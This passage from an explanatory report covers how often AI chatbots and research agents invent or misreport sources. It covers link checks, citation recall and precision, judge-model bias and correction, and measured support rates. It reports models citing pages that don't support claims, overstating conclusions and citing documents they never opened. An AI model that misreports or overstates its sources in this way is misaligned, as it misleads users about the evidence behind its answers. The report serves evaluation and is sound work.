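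Other errors make the rates too low. The test excludes addresses at sites that refuse automated visitors, including many academic publishers. Rao and colleagues opened 383 such addresses in a real browser and classified 99.7% as "not dead". But for 84% of them, the browser reached only a paywall or some other barrier. Reaching a barrier shows that the site works but not that the article exists, so the test could miss an invented address at a publisher that blocks every program. The published rates are therefore better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds.

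### Having the model repair its links

Rao and colleagues also let three models use urlhealth to check their links while answering 435 of the experts' questions. The models could replace links that failed, over several rounds if necessary. Gemini had to search first and check afterwards, because its API didn't allow both at once.

| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | Left unknown | Average number of rounds |
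|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4.1 |

The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. Elsewhere the paper classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably fabricated even with the tool. That figure covers every address the model proposed, so it may include some the model later dropped. GPT-5.1 also gave 11 addresses per question here, down from 46 in the main study, so some of the improvement may come from citing fewer pages. The experiment measured only whether pages load, so a model could have replaced a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the answer.

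An automatic check cannot determine the status of 10–20% of addresses. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unknown addresses from the main study in a real browser. About 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a barrier on a working site and 11% were dead.

The tool didn't work well for GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. In a preliminary run, 7.5% of the links in its final answers failed. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, so 48 fabricated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds.

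A builder can have the program delete any address that fails the test, rather than rely on the model to do it. The program can also reject any address that the search didn't return, which keeps out most invented addresses. The link check is then mainly needed for pages that have gone offline.

### Invented references in published work

People also publish invented references under their own names, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases. In June 2026, the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents that had been public since October 2025, after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

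GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checks each of the report's 45 references. Five were accurate, 28 garbled the details of a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. Many of the claims attached to the garbled references were also wrong. For example, the report appears to cite a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, although the press release doesn't mention AI. GPTZero sells a tool that detects such references, but the Financial Times confirmed the errors, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar problems in several reports from another large consulting firm.

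*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of invented references in scientific papers, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Because a reference that matches nothing in the databases may just be obscure or badly formatted, the researchers measured how common unmatched references were before ChatGPT and counted only the later increase. By August 2025, this increase was 0.2–0.4% of references in three collections of papers and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts preprints in social science and law. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year.

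An assessor could correct urlhealth's results in a similar way. They would first run it on links that people collected before chatbots existed. The share of those links it labels as fabricated would give a rough false alarm rate, which the assessor could subtract from the share it labels as fabricated among a chatbot's links.

This method estimates a total but can't identify which references are false, which usually takes manual work. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented. At SIGCSE TS, one of the conferences it covers, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study of biomedical papers in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues found that one in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

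Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared biology preprints with their published journal versions and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained. Most affected papers had only a few such references among many real ones, so a reader could easily miss them.

### What a live link does not prove

A link can work without leading to the cited source. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the invented references in the mental health test, and 21 of them led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a link checker could have passed them. Seifi and Seyfi found only three working identifiers among 85 invented references, partly because the models often left the identifier out.

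For a journal article, the program should look up the DOI and compare the title, authors and year with the citation. If there is no DOI, it can search for the title. A person should check any mismatch, since the reference may be a garbled version of a real one. For sources that no database covers, the program can ask the model again, in a new conversation, who wrote them. Agrawal and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that models gave inconsistent authors for invented references but accurately recalled those of real papers.

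Ordinary web pages need a similar comparison. Some sites redirect every unknown address to their homepage, and others show a "not found" message but return the status code for a page that loaded normally. An automated link checker would count both as live. Comparing the page's title with the citation catches many of these cases, though a page with the right title may still not contain the claim.

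A real page can also contain invented material. GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the KPMG report. While the report was online, a link to it would have passed the test. To catch the invented material, someone has to check the report's own references.

Finally, working links can break. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. A builder can save a copy of each page in a public archive when the system cites it, so that readers can still see the source if the page goes offline and it isn't later mistaken for a fabricated one.

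## Measuring whether a source supports a statement

Once a link leads to the right page, someone still has to read the page and decide whether it supports the statement. Evaluators do this for a sample of answers and turn the verdicts into a score. They have many ways to calculate one, and Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 300 evaluation metrics in their survey. Most checks of support follow roughly the same steps:

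1. Split the answer into statements.
2. Drop the statements that need no citation.
3. Pair each remaining statement with the sources cited for it.
4. Fetch the text of those sources.
5. Decide whether the text supports the statement.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Mistakes in the early steps, such as splitting an answer into claims, are easy to miss. *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers, had two people with legal training check the tool's verdicts, but they saw only the claims the tool had split out, so they couldn't notice any it had dropped. A builder can test for this by having someone split a few answers by hand. Each statement also has to make sense on its own, as AIS requires.

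In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people sort statements by where their content came from. They traced 87% to the retrieved documents. The rest repeated the user's question, were inferred from earlier statements or came from the model's memory, and *CiteEval* leaves all of these out of the score. Leaving out a repeated question makes sense, but leaving out a fact from memory does not. In one of the paper's examples, an answer gives the formula of phenol when the documents mention only its molar mass. If the formula were wrong, the score would not change. An evaluator who wants to catch hallucinations should count such a statement as having no source.

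The usual mistake in the fifth step is to accept a page because it covers the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) therefore told its legal annotators to judge whether the cited authority supported the specific proposition.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Citation recall is the share of statements that their sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. In symbols, φ(P, s) is 1 if the text P supports the statement s, and 0 otherwise. For a statement s that cites a set of sources C:

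- The recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, reading all the sources together.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, c can't support the statement alone, and the other sources support it without c.
- The precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant.

Recall is then the average over statements, and precision the average over citations.

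Suppose the Harbour Pool's notice has a fourth line, "Tickets are on sale at the desk", below the three about opening hours and children. A chatbot gives an answer with five statements:

| Statement | Lines cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under eight must swim with an adult. | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| On a Tuesday in July the pool opens at 6 a.m. | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 1 |
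| A ticket costs £5. | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The pool is 25 metres long. | none | 0 | – |
| On a Monday in March the pool opens at 7 a.m. | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 0 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. The July opening needs both lines, because neither supports it alone. In the last row, line 1 is enough and line 3 adds nothing. If line 3 had also given the March hours, it would have counted as precise. Gao and colleagues allow such duplicates because human writers also cite extra sources for important claims.

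A system can score well on both measures and still be useless. Gao and colleagues got almost perfect scores by copying out the top search result as the answer and citing it. ALCE therefore also measures whether answers are fluent and correct.

Recall also doesn't show why a statement failed. The chatbot may have invented the ticket price, while the pool's length may come from a page it read but didn't cite. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases in deep research agents by comparing the sentences each component wrote with the material it had received. In AI-Q, Nvidia's deep research agent, the component that assembles the report caused most of the errors. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Builders need this breakdown because the two problems have different remedies.

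### Choices that change the score

The pool answer gets very different scores under other reasonable rules:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count all five statements (ALCE recall) | 3/5 (60%) |
| Count only statements with a citation | 3/4 (75%) |
| Judge each source separately | 2/6 (33%) |
| Count only answers with every statement supported | 0/1 (0%) |

*CiteEval* offers both of the first two rules. Ignoring uncited statements fits what users can check, but it rewards a system for citing only its easiest claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) judges each pair of statement and source separately. The July opening fails twice under that rule, so answers that combine sources score lower. SourceCheckup, a pipeline for medical answers described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), is more lenient and accepts a statement if any source in the answer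 supports it, even if the link is in the wrong place. It also reports the share of answers in which every statement is supported, which falls quickly as answers get longer. For example, if each statement has an independent 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of ten-statement answers pass.

**Partial support.** ALCE gives no credit to a statement that is only partly supported. In the medical test described earlier, most of Claude Opus 5's claims had only partial support, so it could look poor or excellent depending on whether partial support counts. *CiteEval*'s annotators rated statements from 1 to 5. They gave 62% the top rating and 10% the lowest, and the other 28% would pass or fail depending on the cutoff. Those ratings also reflect redundant or weak sources, so they don't measure support alone. For most purposes, three grades (full, partial and none) are enough, with the share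 of fully supported statements as the main score.

Onweller and colleagues let a citation cover all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Hirsch and colleagues use a language model to work out which citations belong to a sentence. Letting a citation cover more sentences gives more statements a source, but it can also pair a sentence with an unrelated source. The best rule is the one readers would assume from the layout. If each link appears directly after a sentence, they will probably think it covers only that sentence.

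An evaluator that reads only the beginning of a page misses evidence near the bottom. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that cutting passages off at a fixed length makes the measured rate of unsupported citations several times higher. They move a window through the whole passage instead. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters when checking relevance, which is less risky because the topic of a page is usually clear from its start. An evaluator can read the stored copy of a page to check whether the model reported its source correctly, or the live page to see what a reader will find.

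**Unreachable pages.** A paywall can prevent an evaluator from checking a statement, but it isn't evidence against the statement. Suppose an answer has 100 statements with one source each, the evaluator can open 90 of the sources, and 63 of those support their statements. The score is 70% if the evaluator leaves out the ten unreachable pages and 63% if the evaluator counts them as failures. It would be 73% if all ten supported their statements. Reporting the range 63–73% is more honest than picking one figure, and opening the ten pages by hand will usually narrow it.

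### Trained classifiers and general models

Checking sources by hand is slow, so most large evaluations have a model judge whether a source supports a statement. ALCE used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Other evaluations prompt a general-purpose model such as GPT to make the judgment.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements from seven existing data sets. It used macro-F1, a measure that gives both classes equal weight and on which random guessing would score about 50%. The best judges reached around 80%. On test sets similar to the training data, a classifier with 11 billion parameters averaged 78.5% after training on about 13,000 examples, while GPT-4 averaged 73.3% without that training. On questions from experts in various fields,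 no judge scored above 62%.

Li, Yue and colleagues examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. They attributed over 66% to the model missing details, such as numbers, or failing to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole page, while the model had seen only an extract. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may therefore have been correct for the text the model received.

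Newer classifiers do better than these judges on some tasks. Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, trained small models to classify claims about scientific papers as supported, overstated, on the same topic but without the evidence, or irrelevant. Their full system scored 89.5% macro-F1. In an earlier test, one of its models accepted 28 of 1,133 claims that lacked full support and rejected 61 of 1,029 supported ones. However, claims about the same paper could appear in both the training and test data, so the model may do worse on new papers. It also takes at most 512 tokens of input, so a search has to pick out the relevant paragraphs first.

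A trained classifier takes little compute to run and gives the same result each time, so it suits a builder who has a few thousand labelled examples from the right field. A general model is easier to start with because it needs only instructions and can handle a long page.

### How well judges agree with people

Evaluators usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. ALCE's classifier reached 0.70 with human raters on recall but only 0.53 on precision, partly because it couldn't recognise partial support. More recent judges often agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, the judge reached 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, while the annotators reached 0.85 with each other. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 for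 GPT-4o mini on five tasks, with 200 samples for each. Hirsch and colleagues' method reached 0.62 on the harder task of also naming the type of error, compared with 0.71 between people.

Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4, as SourceCheckup's judge, agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but a judge no more accurate than the doctors could get the same result. Suppose the judge and three doctors are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Any two doctors will agree on 82% of the questions, but the judge will agree with the doctors' majority on 88%, because the majority corrects some individual mistakes.

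The choice of test items also affects the figures. *GANDR* kept only the 131 of 148 items on which its two annotators agreed. This gives clean labels but removes the hardest cases, so it probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal reports, κ was 0.82 for the labels and 0.87 for the scores derived from them. Some neighbouring labels receive the same score, so confusing them doesn't change the score.

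### Strict judges, lenient judges and other biases

A judge can have a high κ even if its errors all run in one direction. In the medical test, the judge gave the lower grade whenever it disagreed with an annotator. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) similarly found that GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims, out of 102, that a person considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. In *AttributionBench*, GPT-4 had the opposite bias on experts' questions, accepting unsupported claims about twice as often as it rejected supported ones.

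Goo and colleagues show how much this matters. They ran five judges on the same answers from scientific research agents, and the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the judges on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
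| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The judges differed mainly in their cutoffs for counting a claim as supported. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs for the three judges that gave a continuous score, all three separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. With their usual cutoffs, though, they rarely flagged the same citations, and one judge accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that another flagged. Two studies' rates are therefore comparable only if both used the same judge and procedure.

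Judges can also favour text from their own model family. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to check answers from New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4, and cautioned that this might have inflated GPT-4's accuracy of about 85%. Goo and colleagues cite other research in which the length of a text biased judges' verdicts or judges contradicted their earlier verdicts. Using a judge from a different developer, hiding which system wrote the answer and repeating some of the checks will reduce or reveal these problems.

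A judge becomes less reliable as a measure once a system uses it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 percentage points but recall as judged by people by only 4.6, so the automatic score overstated a real improvement.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

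If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If u is the true share of unsupported statements, the judge will flag 0.90u + 0.10(1 − u) of all statements. Solving for u gives:

u = (share flagged − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

If the judge flags 33% of statements, the estimate is (0.33 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 29%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same correction for accuracy and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

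The weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies random error. Here, dividing by 0.80 turns a one-point error in the flagged share into 1.25 points. For a judge that catches 60% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 40% of supported ones, the divisor is 0.20, and the same error becomes five points.

The error rates must also be measured on material similar to the answers being checked. On SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of supported claims. If it had rejected supported claims at that rate in the research agents' answers, it would have flagged at least 75% of their citations, but it flagged no more than about 18%. Putting its SciFact error rates into the formula would therefore give a negative share of unsupported citations.

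The judge's error rates may need to be measured separately for each system, even when the systems answer the same questions. Suppose 20% of statements are unsupported in both systems, and the judge catches 90% of those. It also wrongly flags 5% of system A's supported statements and 15% of system B's, perhaps because B writes longer sentences. The judge will then flag 22% of A's statements and 30% of B's. Correcting both figures with the average false alarm rate of 10% gives estimates of 15% for A and 25% for B, although the true rate is 20% for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about sharing a correction in this way. It recommends reporting the judge's error rates, the number of labelled examples behind them and whether the systems shared a correction.

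A corrected rate doesn't show which statements are unsupported. To flag those for human review, a builder can set the judge's cutoff using a method from Goo and colleagues. The builder collects citations that people have found unsupported and sorts them by the judge's score, lowest first. With 99 such citations and a target of catching 90%, the cutoff is the 90th score, and the system flags anything at or below it. The method guarantees that target only if future errors resemble the collected ones. When Goo and colleagues set the cutoff using unrelated paragraphs from the same papers, which are easy to reject, it caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims. The examples should therefore be real mistakes from the system in use.

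### A sampling plan for a deployer

A deployer can get a useful estimate without a judge model. They can collect all the answers from a typical month, split them into statements, drop those that need no citation, and draw 400 of the rest at random. Drawing from many answers matters because statements in the same answer often share a source, so when one is unsupported, others often are too.

One person then reads each statement with its sources, following written rules for partial support, how much text a citation covers, and pages that can't be opened. A second person should label at least 100 of the statements without seeing the first person's verdicts. If they often disagree, the rules need revising before the score is very informative. Li, Yue and colleagues cite an estimate of about 15 examples an hour for $15, so 400 would take roughly 27 hours and cost $400. Hiring doctors or lawyers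 to do the labeling would cost far more.

The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of unsupported statements and n is the sample size.

| Statements read | Margin if 29% are unsupported | Margin if 5% are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.9 points | ±4.3 points |
| 400 | ±4.4 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±1.4 points |

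If 116 of the 400 statements are unsupported, the unsupported rate is 29%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The formula for this margin works badly when failures are very rare, and the Wilson interval is better in those cases. Goo and colleagues used the Wilson interval for samples of 250 citations, where a flag rate of 0.8% had an interval of 0.2% to 2.9%.

A judge model can make an estimate from the same 400 readings more precise. The deployer runs the judge on 2,000 randomly drawn statements, then has people read 200 that the judge flagged as unsupported and 200 that it passed. Suppose the judge flags 33%, and people find that 78.4% of the flagged statements and 4.3% of the others are unsupported. The estimated share of unsupported statements is then 0.33 × 0.784 + 0.67 × 0.043, or about 29%, with a margin of ±3.1 points. Without the judge, people would have to read more than 800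 statements to get that margin. The method also doesn't need error rates from another data set, because people check the judge on the deployer's own answers.

The overall margin doesn't apply to smaller groups. If only 40 of the 400 statements concern drug doses, the margin for those is about ±14 points, so a deployer worried about doses should draw a separate sample of dose statements. Detecting change also takes more data than measuring a single rate. With 400 hand-read statements before and after an update, a difference of less than about six points could easily be chance. The deployer should repeat the check whenever the model, search index or prompt changes. If the judge changes, the deployer should first run the new one on the old sample, so that a stricter judge isn't mistaken for a worse system.

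## How often real sources fail to support the statements they are cited for

A cited page can exist, load and cover the right subject without supporting the statement attached to it. In one case that reached a Munich court, the cited article was real but was about other companies. Published failure rates range from about one claim in ten to well over half. The studies test different systems on different questions, and they count different things.

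### Deep research reports

Onweller and colleagues published the broadest comparison in May 2026. They gave 14 models web search and had them write reports with links in response to questions from two public test sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. A judge model then checked whether each page was on the sentence's topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A citation failed the check for factual support if the page contradicted the facts or omitted them, or if the judge model's verdict was uncertain. The table shows the 11 commercial models.

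| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
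| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of the pages supported the facts they were cited for. A reader who skimmed the linked page would usually notice nothing wrong. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat every model except Opus 4.5. The three open models often failed at an earlier step, producing a report with valid citations for only 17–40% of the questions.

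The exact figures are less certain than they look. The paper gives 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which fits 30 questions per model rather than 130. The pairing rule also lowers the scores, because it applies each citation to the uncited sentences before it. If a citation comes at the end of three sentences and the page supports only the last, it fails for the other two.

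Even at the best rate in the table, 77%, a report with 40 cited statements would have an average of 40 × (1 − 0.77), or about 9, that their sources don't support. At 39%, it would have about 24. If the failures are independent, most reports at the 77% rate will have between 4 and 14 unsupported statements, and only about one in 35,000 will have none. A reader who checks five of the 40 citations at random in a report at that rate has roughly a one in four chance of finding nothing wrong. The support rate has to exceed 97.5% for the average to fall below one unsupported statement per report.

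### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each report. The table shows the share of citations whose pages supported the facts they were cited for.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
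| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, though at least 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models increasingly confuse facts from different pages as the amount of material grows.

The first row is probably the least reliable. A model limited to two tool calls finds little to cite, and 78.6% could mean just 11 supported citations out of 14. Without that row, GPT-5.4's score declines only slowly before dropping sharply at 150 calls. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower in the main comparison (54.2%) than at any depth in this test, so something other than the number of calls affects the results by several points. The decline is still consistent enough that a builder should measure support at several search limits before paying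 for more searches.

### Why DeepResearch Bench gives higher figures

In 2025, Du, Xu and colleagues reported that 78–94% of the citations from leading systems were accurate, based on the citation check in their benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. Those systems were older than the ones Onweller and colleagues tested, so better models are unlikely to explain the higher accuracy. The difference comes largely from what each study counts.

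The DeepResearch Bench check covers only statements that have a citation, so it misses sentences that needed a source and had none. When Hirsch and colleagues ran Nvidia's AI-Q agent on the benchmark's 50 English questions, the reports' citation precision was 87.6%, but their citation recall, which also counts those unsourced sentences, was only 64.5%.

The check is also lenient about partial support. Its instructions let the judge accept a statement if the page contains all or some of the statement's facts, and they exclude pages with no usable content. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, counting partial support turned a poor score into an excellent one. Onweller and colleagues also look only at cited statements, but their judge counts uncertain cases as failures. A reported accuracy of 90% can mean only that nine in ten cited pages contain some of the statement's facts, which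 is much less than readers are likely to assume.

### Google's AI Overviews

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. It ran the searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked each of its claims against the cited text. The first two rows of the table come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

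| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that the sources didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% (calculated) | 39% |

Google's answers were right more often after the change, but readers could confirm fewer of them from the links. Length may be one reason, since an overview with more claims is more likely to contain an unsupported one, even if each claim is as reliable as before. The linked pages supported 67% of the individual claims in Gemini 3's overviews.

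"Correct" here refers only to the question asked. Search Engine Land describes an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. Google also made mistakes after finding the right page. It linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it misread a tourism website and named the Neuse instead of the Little River.

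Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, which makes them harder than usual. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. The similar scores largely answer the complaint about errors, but the corrected version draws on the same questions, so it can't show how well Google does on ordinary searches.

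Oumi's choice of evidence matters more for the support figures. Most links in an overview point to a particular fragment of a page. Oumi left out overviews with any other kind of citation and checked the claims against the linked fragments alone, so it counted a claim as unsupported even if the same page supported it two paragraphs further down. Oumi also acknowledges that Google may give its model text that the overview doesn't link to. The 56% is thus a good measure of whether the linked passage is enough, but too high for a reader willing to read the whole page. Oumi checked HallOumi by hand on only 25 correct overviews, and it sells tools for building such models.

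*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims in March and April 2026, much lower than Oumi's 33%. Checking more of each page or asking easier questions would lower the rate, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap each explains. The rise between Oumi's two rounds is harder to attribute to its method, which stayed the same.

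### Medicine and news

SourceCheckup, the medical pipeline described earlier, found that between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Misplaced links can't explain these failures, because SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it. The models tested date from 2024 and earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models.

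For news, the largest human assessment is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major factual errors in 20%. The sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers, but fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the others. Because this category includes missing sources as well as misleading ones, 31% is not the share of citations that failed. Still, trained people also found the problem, so it is hard to dismiss the automatic measurements as the result of overly strict judge models.

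### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer models rarely invent a source when they can search, but they still misreport real ones. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) had research agents collect measurements of how calcium binds to troponin, a muscle protein. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral 3.5 and Edison QA3 invented no references. But only 35–40% of the values taken from the reports by Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Edison QA3 matched the experts' data. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers the experts had chosen, so the low scores may partly reflect missing values rather than wrong ones.

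In September, Amani and colleagues looked for the source of each claim in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They used donated conversations and a controlled test with newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The citations directly after a claim supported 30–46% of claims, though the wording doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all claims or only of those with some source. Citations elsewhere in the same answer supported some of the others. For 14–53% of all claims, the only support was in search results that the answer didn't cite, and at least 15–20% had no support in anything the search returned.

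In many of these failures, therefore, the model probably had evidence but misplaced or omitted the citation. That is better than invention, but in both cases the reader sees a link to a page that doesn't contain the claim. Claims with no support anywhere were also the least accurate, averaging 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy in ChatGPT's answers, compared with 3.47 for claims that their own citations supported. To protect the donors' privacy, Amani and colleagues had each company's answers judged by a model from the same company, which may have inflated the ratings and makes comparisons between companies unreliable.

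Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested still newer models in October. They studied what they call smoothing, in which a conclusion has some support but is stronger than the evidence allows. One report, for example, concluded that a method of training models across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data, but the cited papers showed only that the method reduces it.

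For each conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (fair) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table shows the results on ResearcherBench, a set of research questions. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents, and the GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search.

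| System | Overstated (score of 3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These rates are not comparable with the support rates above, because they cover only a report's main conclusions, and a conclusion can count as overstated even if every page cited for it supports it. Scores in the middle of the scale are also a matter of opinion. Two people who scored 73 of the claims gave the same score 58% of the time, and one of them agreed on only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more. The second column may therefore be much too high, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between Gemini and the two GPT models.

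The way a question is asked can encourage overstatement. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed overstatement more often when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. The model then picked one and dropped the qualifications that would have weakened the case for it. A user who asks when each approach works better may get a more accurate answer.

### Citing pages without opening them

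One cause is that models cite documents they haven't opened. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two thirds of their reports, they opened no pages. Luna worked mostly from the search tool's extracts, which had a median length of 585 characters. An extract that short may include a study's main result, but it will often leave out the conditions under which the result holds.

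Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether the two models would overstate fewer conclusions if given the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match their conclusions to the strength of the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were still overstated.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions only | 26% | 44% |
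| With the full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Neither change by itself reduced Luna's overstatement much, but together they removed more than half of the overstatement in both models. This makes sense, since a model can't mention exceptions it has never seen, even when instructed to. The revised reports often kept the same main conclusion and added its limits. They were also 30–40% longer, and the full documents contain far more text to process, so the improvement requires more time and computation.

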